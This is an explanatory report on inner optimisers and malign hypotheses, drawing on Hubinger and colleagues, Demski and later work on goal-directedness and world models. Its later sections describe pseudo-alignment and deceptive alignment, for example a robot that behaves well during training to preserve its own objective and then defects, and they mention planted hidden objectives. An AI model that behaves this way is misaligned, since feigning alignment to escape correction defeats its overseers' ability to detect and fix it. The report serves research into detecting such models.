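# Inner optimisers and malign hypotheses: what they are, and whether one way of detecting them works at every level of learning

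## Learners, hypotheses and levels of learning

In AI safety research, an inner optimiser is a trained model that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, and a capable model that pursues the wrong objective could do great harm. Researchers therefore want to recognise such a model before anyone relies on it.

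But developers also train models to grade the answers of the model a user talks to, and they let software choose some of the settings for training runs. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment), wrote in December 2020 that knowing how to recognise a dangerous optimiser inside a model that answers questions would also help people find one inside the model that grades the answers, or inside the process that produces graders. His claim takes up half a sentence and depends on several ideas about learning that need explaining first.

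### Training as search, learning as weighing

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. Developers choose a measure of error on some training data and an algorithm that changes the parameters so as to reduce it. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. At each step it works out how a small change in every parameter would alter the error L, and then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it:

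θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the error, and η for the size of the step.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats this procedure as a search. Each setting of the parameters is a possible model, and training moves through these models towards ones that score well. The paper calls the search process the *base optimiser* and the criterion it uses to select models the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, the base objective is generally the model's expected reward.

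The base optimiser is guided only by the score. Two models that give identical outputs on all the training data get the same score, even if they would give very different outputs on a question outside that data. Which model training produces then depends on other things, such as where the search started and what kinds of function the network represents easily.

Statisticians have another way to describe learning. A Bayesian learner does not move from one model to the next. It keeps a whole collection of *hypotheses*, each of them a candidate model or program that assigns probabilities to the data, and it gives each one a weight. The weight before any data arrive is the *prior*. When data d arrive, the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis h by the probability that h gave to those data, and rescales so that the weights again sum to one:

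P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)

A common choice of prior favours simplicity. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, can then be written as a formula in which a hypothesis of n bits gets a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. If the longer one gives the observed data sixteen times the probability that the shorter one does, it ends up ahead by two to one. If the two give the data the same probability, the ratio stays at eight to one however much data comes in, so only the prior, or some kind of evidence other than the data, can separate them.

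"Simple" here means simple in a given language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs all possible programs. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) points out that the beginning of such a program, its prefix, can redefine the language in which the rest is written. A prefix can therefore amount to a prior over everything that might follow it, so Solomonoff induction includes something like learning about priors even though it has only one prior itself.

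The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, on the website Gwern.net, has a table that matches parts of other learning processes to the prior and the update in Bayesian learning. In gradient descent, the prior is the random starting values of the parameters and the update is each gradient step. In evolution, the prior is the frequency of a gene variant and the update is differences in fitness. In a market, the prior is traders' starting wealth and the update is their profits. The correspondence is suggestive but limited. Ordinary gradient descent ends with one model and keeps no record of the alternatives it passed over, so an argument about what a Bayesian learner does with a dangerous hypothesis does not automatically apply to a neural network.

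### Levels of learning

A hypothetical company runs a question-answering service using an *answerer*, a model that takes a question and returns an answer. The company cannot pay people to grade millions of answers, so it collects thousands of human ratings and trains a second model, the *judge*, on them. The judge takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which serves as the base objective for the answerer. Soon the company needs separate judges for medicine, law and programming, and tuning each one by hand is slow, so it builds a *judge-trainer*, a procedure that turns a set of human ratings into a judge. The judge-trainer is also learned, because the company adjusts it according to how well its earlier judges agreed with later, more careful human verdicts.

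These are three *levels of learning*. The answerer learns to answer, the judge learns what a good answer is, and the judge-trainer learns how to learn what a good answer is. The company could also train a procedure that makes judge-trainers, which would add a fourth level.

Demski arrives at the same levels by considering how to give an AI system the right values. Developers could write the values down, but he expects that anything they can write down will fail under heavy optimisation. They could have the system learn the values from people, but then they must specify how it learns, and a mistake there can lead the system to manipulate those people or to wirehead, which means taking control of its own reward signal. They could also have it learn how to learn values, but then they need an objective for that learning. Each added level seems to him to help, but it leaves developers with a new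 specification problem at the top.

Machine learning has a standard form for two adjacent levels, under the name of meta-learning. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set it out, an inner loop fits the parameters θ of a model to the examples of one task, and an outer loop adjusts the settings ω that govern how the inner loop learns. Written compactly:

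ω* = arg min over ω of Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ(ω))

The term θᵢ(ω) stands for the parameters that the inner loop reaches on task i under settings ω, and Lᵢ stands for the resulting model's error on test data from that task. The settings can be as simple as the step size η, but they can also include the inner loop's objective, which is the case that matters for the company and its judges.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a real example of that case, a 2018 DeepMind system that learned to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game Quake. Thirty agents learned within each match from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. Between matches, an outer process replaced the weaker agents with mutated copies of the stronger ones, and the mutations also changed the internal rewards. The real goal was to win, but a win or a loss gives at most one bit of information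 about thousands of actions, so learning from it alone is slow. The agents learned faster from the internal rewards, but these could mislead them, so the outer process slowly corrected the rewards based on wins and losses.

Learning at one level can also disrupt learning at another. Van Duijn and colleagues call meta-learning static when a completed stage of training stays fixed, and dynamic when the loops run at the same time and change each other's targets. If the company retrains its judge while the answerer is still learning from it, the answerer's target keeps changing and training may become unstable. Errors may also grow when the same underlying model both generates and corrects the output.

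In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) describes learning in nature in the same nested form, with three scales. Over generations, evolution supplies knowledge of structure that holds nearly everywhere, such as an intuitive grasp of physics. Within a lifetime, an animal learns the general shape of its tasks, such as how to navigate cities. Within a single task, it adapts quickly, as when a visitor looks for a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar town. Each slower scale provides a prior for the faster one below it. In one of the earliest experiments on meta-learning, monkeys saw two new objects every six trials, with a reward under only one of them. After many such sets, the monkeys had learned how to learn each new set, guessing on the first trial and choosing correctly from then on.

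The number of levels can matter in practice. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) presents a system with three such loops and reports that optimisation failed when the design did not account for all three. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the outer loop of meta-learning to evolution and the inner loop to individual learning. Hubinger and colleagues also describe evolution as a base optimiser that produced human brains, but they offer this only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

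Language models add an even faster level. A model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, while its parameters stay fixed. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) makes this kind of learning explicit with network layers that keep training as they read their input. The paper places that learning "one level below" regular training and notes that designers could nest many more levels inside it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) orders the levels by how often each part of a system updates, with the slowest at the top.

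Researchers use "inner" and "outer" in conflicting ways. Behrouz and colleagues call the initial training of a language model the outermost loop, while Van Duijn and colleagues call the resulting model the inner loop and assign the examples in the prompt to the outer one. It is safer to order learners by which one sets the terms on which another learns. The judge-trainer does this for the judge, and the judge does it for the answerer, so the judge-trainer is at the highest level.

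How many levels a system has also depends on how one defines a level. Behrouz and colleagues show that gradient descent with momentum, a routine refinement that keeps a running summary of past gradients, is already a two-level learner by their definition. A running summary is too simple to contain a scheming optimiser, so claims about what dangerous optimisers look like "at each level" can only apply to levels where the thing learned is rich enough to contain a search.

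Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an inner optimiser from a meta-optimiser, which is a system whose assigned task is to produce or tune optimisers. The company's judge-trainer is a meta-optimiser, since its task is to optimise judges, and its developers know that it searches. An inner optimiser could arise in the answerer or the judge without anyone having asked for one, because searching helped with the task. This difference complicates the transfer of knowledge between levels. An inspector who found a search inside the answerer would learn something new, but would already expect one inside the judge-trainer and would have to ask what it was for.

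### Judging answers and judging how they come about

People can correct a learning system in two ways. *Behavioural feedback* is a judgement on its outputs alone. *Process-level feedback* is a judgement on how it arrives at them, and this includes a verdict on a hypothesis itself. Both are possible at every level of the company's system:

| Learner | Behavioural feedback | Process-level feedback |
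|---|---|---|
| Answerer | A doctor marks a medical answer as wrong | An engineer finds that the model works out what the judge will score highly, and marks the model as bad although its answers are correct |
| Judge | A panel disagrees with the score it gave an answer | An engineer finds that the score rises with flattery, and rejects the judge |
| Judge-trainer | Its judges do badly on fresh human ratings | A reviewer traces how it chose between two judges, and objects to a step |

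The engineer's complaint about the answerer shows why outputs may not be enough. As long as the judge scores accurately, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the judge will score highly" lead to the same behaviour. Where the judge errs, the second rule gets the higher score. Demski makes this point about reward in the discussion below *Learning Normativity*. The model that best predicts a reward signal is one that correctly identifies the source of the signal as the button that delivers it, while its designers would like it to treat reward as a sign of what people value. He holds that feedback on behaviour cannot remove this sort of error, but that people could point to right and wrong kinds of reasoning. Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) describes what that might involve. People would examine the code or network of many question-answering systems, including toy examples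 of bad behaviour, and label each "ok" or "bad". They would also step through a system as it ran and mark the bad steps.

For a Bayesian learner, process-level feedback means changing the weights directly. A person can delete a hypothesis however well it fits the data, but the learner does not generalise from the deletion to similar hypotheses. Suppose three programs have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two lighter ones share a prefix. Someone finds that one of the lighter two is dangerous and deletes it. Ideally the other would come under suspicion too, but the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, so its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A person correcting such a learner would have to find every dangerous hypothesis separately. Demski therefore wants a system that learns what makes a hypothesis bad from people's judgements of hypotheses, though he concedes that people often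 cannot understand a model well enough to judge it.

Whether feedback counts as process-level or behavioural depends on which learner it is applied to. If an engineer inspects a judge's internals and objects to what they find, that is process-level feedback on the judge. It is also behavioural feedback one level up, on the judge-trainer, because the judge is the judge-trainer's output. A lesson about one learner is therefore always some evidence about the learner that made it. Demski makes a considerably stronger claim, which does not follow from this alone, that an inspector can also learn from it what to look for *inside* the judge-trainer.

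### The claim of December 2020

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published on 2 December 2020, opens with a list of criteria for a good learning system. One is "Between-Level Sharing". If a system is to learn at every level, and there is no highest level, no amount of human feedback could cover each level separately, so what the system learns at one level must help at the others. Demski gives Occam's razor as one example of knowledge that would transfer. His other example is the claim this report examines, that "information about what malign inner optimizers look like is the same at each level." By "malign" he means, roughly, disposed to cause catastrophe if relied on.

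The same criterion appears in *Learning Normativity*, the earlier of the two posts, but without the sentence about malign optimisers. That post calls Occam's razor a good starting rule at all levels, or at least at all those above the lowest. The two examples, Occam's razor and malign optimisers, are less alike than their shared sentence suggests. Occam's razor can be stated in a few words and applies to anything with a description length. A description of malign optimisers would have to specify something about their contents, and the contents of an answerer and of a judge-trainer may have little in common.

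Demski offered the claim as part of a design criterion, without a proof or experiment to support it. In the comments under the post, he stood by his criteria as stated, but said he did not think he had yet explained well why all of them mattered or how they fitted together.

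## What counts as an inner optimiser

Whether malign inner optimisers look alike at every level of learning depends first on which models the term covers. Most discussion starts from the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues. Demski calls this definition standard but has argued in several essays that it may be too narrow.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, and scores them by an objective that it explicitly represents. When training produces a model that is an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek prefix they use as the opposite of *meta*. "Inner optimiser" is another name for a mesa-optimiser.

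Suppose the company's answerer internally forms twenty candidate answers to a question, estimates the score the judge would give each, and outputs the one with the highest estimate. The possible answers are the space of options, the estimated score is the objective, and the comparison of candidates is the search. A different answerer could return exactly the same answers without being an optimiser, if it went straight from question to answer through learned associations.

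The paper's example is a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but no process inside it compares options. The optimiser was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible objects for one that would do the job. Most image classifiers are like the cap, in that training optimised them to label pictures accurately but they do not generally search for anything themselves.

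The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so good results alone don't qualify a system as an inner optimiser. Hubinger defended this choice on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. He argued that if a model that searches and a model that follows heuristics score equally well, which one training produces depends on training's inductive biases (its tendency to find some kinds of model more readily than others), and these act on a model's internals. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers understand behaviour far better than internals. Hubinger agreed, but replied that when two models behave the same in training, behaviour cannot explain why training found one rather than the other.

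This choice makes the definition hard to apply. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same 2019 work, acknowledges that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer" and that neural networks are difficult to interpret, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

An inner optimiser is a whole neural network that implements an optimisation process. The term can suggest a small agent inside a larger network, but Hubinger and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. If the answerer drafts candidates and compares them, then the answerer is the inner optimiser. Finding no separate "optimiser module" in it therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

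### The objective inside and the objective on display

The *mesa-objective* is the criterion an inner optimiser actually uses in its search, while the *behavioural objective* is the one its behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed actions.

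Everything has a behavioural objective. A brick perfectly maximises an objective that gives 1 for doing whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else, so knowing that a system has a behavioural objective tells us nothing about it. Only some systems have a mesa-objective. This matters because, once training has finished, the model's outputs depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective. The drafting answerer's mesa-objective is the judge's estimated score, but while the judge is accurate, the answerer's behavioural objective could be mistaken for truth.

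Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Most of the later disagreement is about that assumption.

### Some hard cases

Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, discusses several borderline systems. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, adds a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The table applies the 2019 definition to all of these cases.

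| System | Does it search internally? | Does it represent an objective? | Is it an optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the target temperature | No |
| Plant | No | Not in any one place | No |
| Guided missile | Probably not, it steers by formulae | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, through many possible moves | Yes | Yes |
| Grandmaster with one second to move | Hardly at all | Presumably | Unclear |
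| Evolution | Yes, on most accounts | Not written down anywhere | Depends on the reading |
| Human making a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missile is an awkward case. It may use a simple model of where its target is to work out how to get there. But if it does this with formulae, it has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it does the same damage.

A grandmaster with plenty of time searches through possible sequences of moves, but with only one second she relies on heuristics she built up over years of searching. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* concludes that she is not optimising when she does this, although her move approximates the result of optimisation. Machines can also play very well without searching. The essay cites a rating of 3055 for the Go program AlphaGo Zero with its tree search switched off, which it puts above the best human players.

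Evolution has no stored list of criteria, so on a strict reading it fails the third part of the definition, even though Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimiser. NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that people disagree about whether natural selection, or even gradient descent, counts as search. Humans are a clearer case of an optimiser. They can design computers, which evolution never selected anyone for, and they can decide not to have children, which scores badly on reproductive fitness.

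### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. Demski starts from a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, under which an optimisation process is powerful if it hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. An algorithm that tunes a neural network can construct any point in its space, get a score for it and try another, and only the final choice matters. Demski calls this *selection*, and it is the only kind the 2019 definition covers. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path and cannot try out others, so every correction matters, and the alternatives exist only in an observer's account of what might have happened. Demski calls this *control*.

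The best known way to build a powerful controller is to put selection inside it. A chess program has to play one real game well, which is control, and it chooses its moves by examining many imaginary continuations, which is selection. Its quality as a selector depends on how good its choices are within its model of the game, while its quality as a controller depends on how well it does in the real game. A planner with a bad model of the world can therefore be an excellent selector and still fail as a controller.

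Demski does not manage to make the distinction exact. He considers, for example, defining control by the fact that earlier choices change later options. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, yet this still seems to him like a control problem, because each pull wins or loses real money. He ends up unsure whether he has described two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one. He tentatively concludes that a controller that does no search might be severely misaligned, but would not reason its way to a plan to behave well only until the right moment to misbehave. He adds that nobody understands inner optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

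His later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* goes further and argues that the most useful definition does not require explicit search. Demski sees a continuum between search and memorisation. It starts with brute-force search over every possible strategy, followed by searches guided by heuristics, methods like binary search that exploit a problem's structure but still iterate, methods like calculus that compute a solution directly, decision trees, and finally lookup tables. He proposes the term *mesa-control* for the whole range, meaning any effective strategy for steering towards an objective. He thinks a model that searches and one that does not are equally concerning if they are equally effective.

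Demski argues that a network that does not search could still learn effective strategies for an objective it was not trained on, because a realistic network of this kind would compress what it knows rather than act as a lookup table. It might store knowledge of a goal separately from knowledge of the world and combine the two with something like a formula. Training could then raise the network's score by improving its knowledge of the world, while leaving a wrong goal in place.

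Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the wider definition has the drawback of including any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally *myopic*, roughly those that aim at nothing beyond their immediate output. A question-answerer of that sort is not steering the world toward any outcome, even if its answers are bad. However, Demski could not settle on a definition of "totally myopic".

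In the discussion of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Adam Shimi prefers to define inner optimisers by goal-directedness, whatever algorithm produces it. He expects that a maximally competent system would have a simple internal model built around its goal rather than a mess of heuristics, but he sees no reason why that model must involve search.

Definitions based on behaviour can also cover too much. Alex Flint's well-known definition describes an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even when disturbed. NicholasKees and janus observe that this definition fits the computation inside a network badly. An image classifier takes a huge range of pictures, including noise, and reduces each to a single label, which does not seem to be the kind of optimisation that worries anyone.

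### The view that networks only approximate search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that current networks are unlikely to learn a clean search algorithm. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, using each layer only once. A search that repeats one step many times would therefore need a separate copy of that step in each of many layers, and a network with room for only a few steps of tree search would probably do better with heuristics. The essay predicts that networks will instead learn a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like parts. This collection would become more capable as models grow, with no point at which inner optimisation begins.

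This argument applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for each new piece of text, and the essay accepts that this could support fairly complicated planning.

The essay makes testable predictions. For example, a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) should not rediscover the textbook algorithm, and a language model should use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. A commenter cited experiments in which transformers given only examples in a prompt predicted about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, which is hard to explain by simple heuristics. Another participant doubted that such evidence was conclusive.

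If the essay is right, Demski's claim about levels faces a problem even within a single level. The essay expects that search may look different in different networks. What an inspector learns from one answerer might then not carry over to the next, and a judge-trainer would be even harder to inspect.

NicholasKees and janus give a further reason why learned search could be hard to recognise. Human searchers often do not consider complete solutions. A chess player looks for threats, and someone planning a long trip knows that almost any plan will involve booking a flight. An inspector who looked only for lists of candidate solutions could miss this kind of search. But NicholasKees and janus also argue that general-purpose searches should all take their target as an input, because a search that works for many different problems cannot have one target built into it. An inspector might be able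 to find where the target enters. This is probably the best reason to hope that inner optimisers at different levels have something visible in common.

### Tight definitions

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski asks what a definition would have to do for a safety proof. The paper concentrates on models that perform well in training and then, after deployment, competently pursue goals nobody wanted. "Internal search" is too vague for a proof about such models, so researchers need an operational definition, and Demski wants it to be *tight*. A tight definition covers every dangerous model, though it may also cover harmless ones. A proof that training never produces a model covered by the definition would therefore also show that training never produces a dangerous one.

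By this test, the 2019 definition fails if a model can be dangerous in the way a guided missile is, without searching. The prospectus offers four candidates:

| Candidate definition | Is it tight? | What a detector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation accuracy | Yes, if the guarantee against errors is strong enough | Wrong outputs on new inputs |
| Poor importance-weighted accuracy | No verdict from Demski | Wrong outputs where the stakes are high |
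| Significant inference during deployment | Unknown | Long or sophisticated computation when the model is in use |
| Explicit representation of goals | Unknown | A compact internal description of a goal, used in many situations |

The first candidate ignores everything specific to inner optimisers and treats a dangerous turn in behaviour as an ordinary prediction error, which lets researchers use existing learning theory. But an ordinary guarantee only limits how often a model errs, and a hostile model could make its one error when it would do the most damage. Suppose the answerer gets one question in a million wrong, an error rate of 0.0001 per cent. If that question matters a million times as much as each of the others, it carries about half of the total weight, so the weighted error rate is about 50 per cent. The second candidate accounts for this difference, but someone has to know in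 advance which situations matter most.

The third candidate assumes that an inner optimiser has to do serious planning while in use, so limiting a network's layers or running time might rule one out. The grandmaster gives us a reason to doubt this, because she did her planning beforehand. A trained network could likewise be deployed with good strategies already worked out.

The fourth candidate assumes that a model cannot competently pursue an unintended goal across many situations without a compressed representation of that goal. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a model might pick up one bad habit by generalising wrongly from its training data, but that there is little reason to expect its other habits to serve the same goal unless something inside the model connects them. This candidate includes the missile, and it would give a detector something to look for in both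 a judge-trainer and an answerer. Errors also occur at every level, but an inspector would learn rather little from examples of an answerer's errors about where a judge-trainer will fail.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to turn goal-directedness into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that it pursues a given goal with some degree of reliability β, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. For a single choice among k actions:

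MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/k)]

Here π_β is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal with reliability β would take the action, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β gives that same proportion, with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. Easy goals therefore give low scores. In a small grid world, the score of an optimal policy fell as MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as reaching the goal.

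The measure avoids the problem of the brick only if someone chooses sensible outcomes to measure. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would mean little. If the model pursues an outcome that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes only the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as evidence that there are none.

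Low capability can also look like a lack of goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by testing whether models use their capabilities towards a given task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also look inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls towards a goal square. Its moves were less often optimal on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

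Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small models used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. An observer can therefore compare a move with what the model appears to represent about the grid, and so tell a mistaken map from a different goal. However, the goal came from the prompt. The result shows that a goal can leave readable traces in a network, but the traces of a goal acquired in training may be harder to find.

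### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Planning also requires some knowledge of what actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must have this knowledge. Researchers use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in this theorem it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

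The proof extracts these probabilities from an agent's choices. An experimenter asks the agent to repeat an action in a given state many times, and to achieve one of two results: the next state in question follows at most k times, or it follows more than k times. The agent's first move shows which result it is aiming for, and a competent agent aims for the likelier one. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches from one to the other near the typical number of successes, and this reveals P. For an agent that handles goals of up to n successive steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most:

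√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is one half and δ is 10 per cent, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth for goals of 101 steps and about 0.024 for goals of 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything, and reduces the number of goals an agent must handle.

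A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices give no information about the probabilities. This lends some support to Demski's decision to treat myopic systems differently, since an agent needs a world model only when its goals span several steps.

Richens and colleagues stress that their main theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan, so it does not establish that capable agents search. It also does not identify a goal of the agent's own, because the experimenter supplies the goals. If general competence always comes with a world model, an inspector will find one in every sufficiently capable long-horizon agent, safe or dangerous. To tell them apart, the inspector will have to look at what objective the agent represents and how that objective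 affects what it does.

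## What makes an inner optimiser or a hypothesis malign

A search and a represented objective do not by themselves make a model dangerous, since an ordinary route planner has both. A model without them can still do harm. Discussions of the subject often run together four cases:

| Case | Example | Inner optimiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-alignment: a wrong objective that fits the training data | A maze agent plans routes to red things, because every door in training was red | Yes |
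| Deceptive alignment: a wrong objective with strategic good behaviour | A robot whose objective is corner B goes to corner A until training ends | Yes |
| Malign hypothesis with no inner optimiser | A lunar vehicle follows fixed rules that steer it towards red ground, and drives into a red crater | No |
| Harmless inner optimiser | A maze agent plans routes to doors, whatever their colour | Yes |

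### Wrong objectives that score well

Both maze agents come from an example by Hubinger and colleagues. An agent learns to find its way through mazes where all the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching something red produces the same score in every training maze. The developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

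The agent may go to the blue door. If its objective keeps agreeing with the base objective in all such new settings, it is *robustly aligned*. But it may go just as skilfully to a red object. It is then *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all later data. The agent may also get lost. The red-seeking agent is more worrying than the lost one because its skill carries over to the new mazes but the intended objective does not.

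More practice in the old mazes would not help, because both objectives lead to the same behaviour there. Training can also fail to separate two objectives even when the data are enough to tell them apart. In another example from the same paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward arrives with the light, so an observer could work out that it depends on the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can, so they earn identical rewards.

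Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to show how else a wrong objective can earn a good score:

- A robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
- A robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it comes across the soil in a potted plant.
- A robot minimises the amount of stuff in existence, and its model of the world wrongly implies that vacuuming destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns otherwise.

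The robot that minimises stuff is useful only because of a mistaken belief, so better information would make it less useful. A model can also be pseudo-aligned because its network cannot represent the base objective exactly and it has a close approximation instead.

Pseudo-alignment is a mismatch between two objectives. The harm it does depends on what the model can do and where people use it, and none of these robots poses a catastrophic risk.

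### Good behaviour as a strategy

*Deceptive alignment* is a kind of pseudo-alignment in which the model performs well in training to further its own, different objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and runs five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many of the five episodes as it can. Training can change the robot only after each of the first two episodes. If the robot makes a wrong move in training, training replaces its objective with the base objective. In the example, the robot knows all this.

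If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training alters it and it goes to A in the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. Its objective is therefore better served by behaving perfectly in training and changing immediately afterwards. With only one episode after training, the two plans would tie. The longer people use a model after training it, the more the model gains by waiting.

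Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions that a model must meet to be deceptively aligned:

- Its objective extends across parameter updates, and so beyond the current episode. A robot that counted only the current episode would go straight to B every time.
- It has a model of the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and of what that objective is. Otherwise it has no reason to give up a visit to B now. It need not know which algorithm does the selecting.
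- It expects the threat of modification to go away, either because training will end or because it can remove the threat itself. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

The last condition is about what the model expects, so a model can be deceptively aligned even if its developers never intend to stop training it. A model could learn about its situation while doing its ordinary task. For example, a model that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might need data about current AI, and that data could also describe systems like itself.

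It is harder to say how likely the conditions are. Hubinger and colleagues do not know when training would favour an objective that spans parameter updates, though they think it most plausible when the task requires planning across episodes. Their example is hypothetical. Researchers have since planted hidden objectives in models to test whether anyone can detect them.

Even an inspector who could read a model's representations would have trouble recognising deceptive alignment. After long and varied training, a capable model will probably represent the base objective somewhere. Training may have made the model's own objective match it. Or the model may represent the base objective only as a fact about its situation and have a different objective of its own. In what Hubinger and colleagues call *corrigible alignment*, the model's objective instead refers to that fact and amounts to "do whatever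 training selects for". All three models contain an accurate description of the base objective and behave well in training, so the inspector must find out how the description affects the model's choices.

Further training may not help either. When a model performs well only as a means to its own objective, that objective hardly affects its outputs, so the base optimiser has little to correct.

### Malign hypotheses without a search

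Demski uses *malign hypothesis*, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, for any hypothesis that produces catastrophic output, whether or not it contains an inner optimiser. Matthew Barnett's essay *malign generalization without internal search* describes a model that could fit this definition without searching. Developers train a program to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Two flags mark the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red, and the program learns three rules:

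| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The program does not compare options or predict results. Given a blue landing pad and a red crater, it flies competently to the crater. Landing safely in a crater would not be a catastrophe, so Barnett suggests imagining a vehicle that veers into the crater instead.

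The lander fails in the same way as the red-seeking maze agent, but an inspector who looked only for internal search would flag the maze agent but not the lander.

In the discussion of *malign generalization without internal search*, Hubinger accepted that simple programs can fail like this, but doubted that it makes much difference to serious risks. He thought a model probably needs optimisation to be capable enough to be dangerous, though he said he was quite uncertain about it. Barnett answered that fixed rules can call powerful subroutines, such as one that searches for the fastest route to Paris. The fault would then lie in the rule that decided when to run the search.

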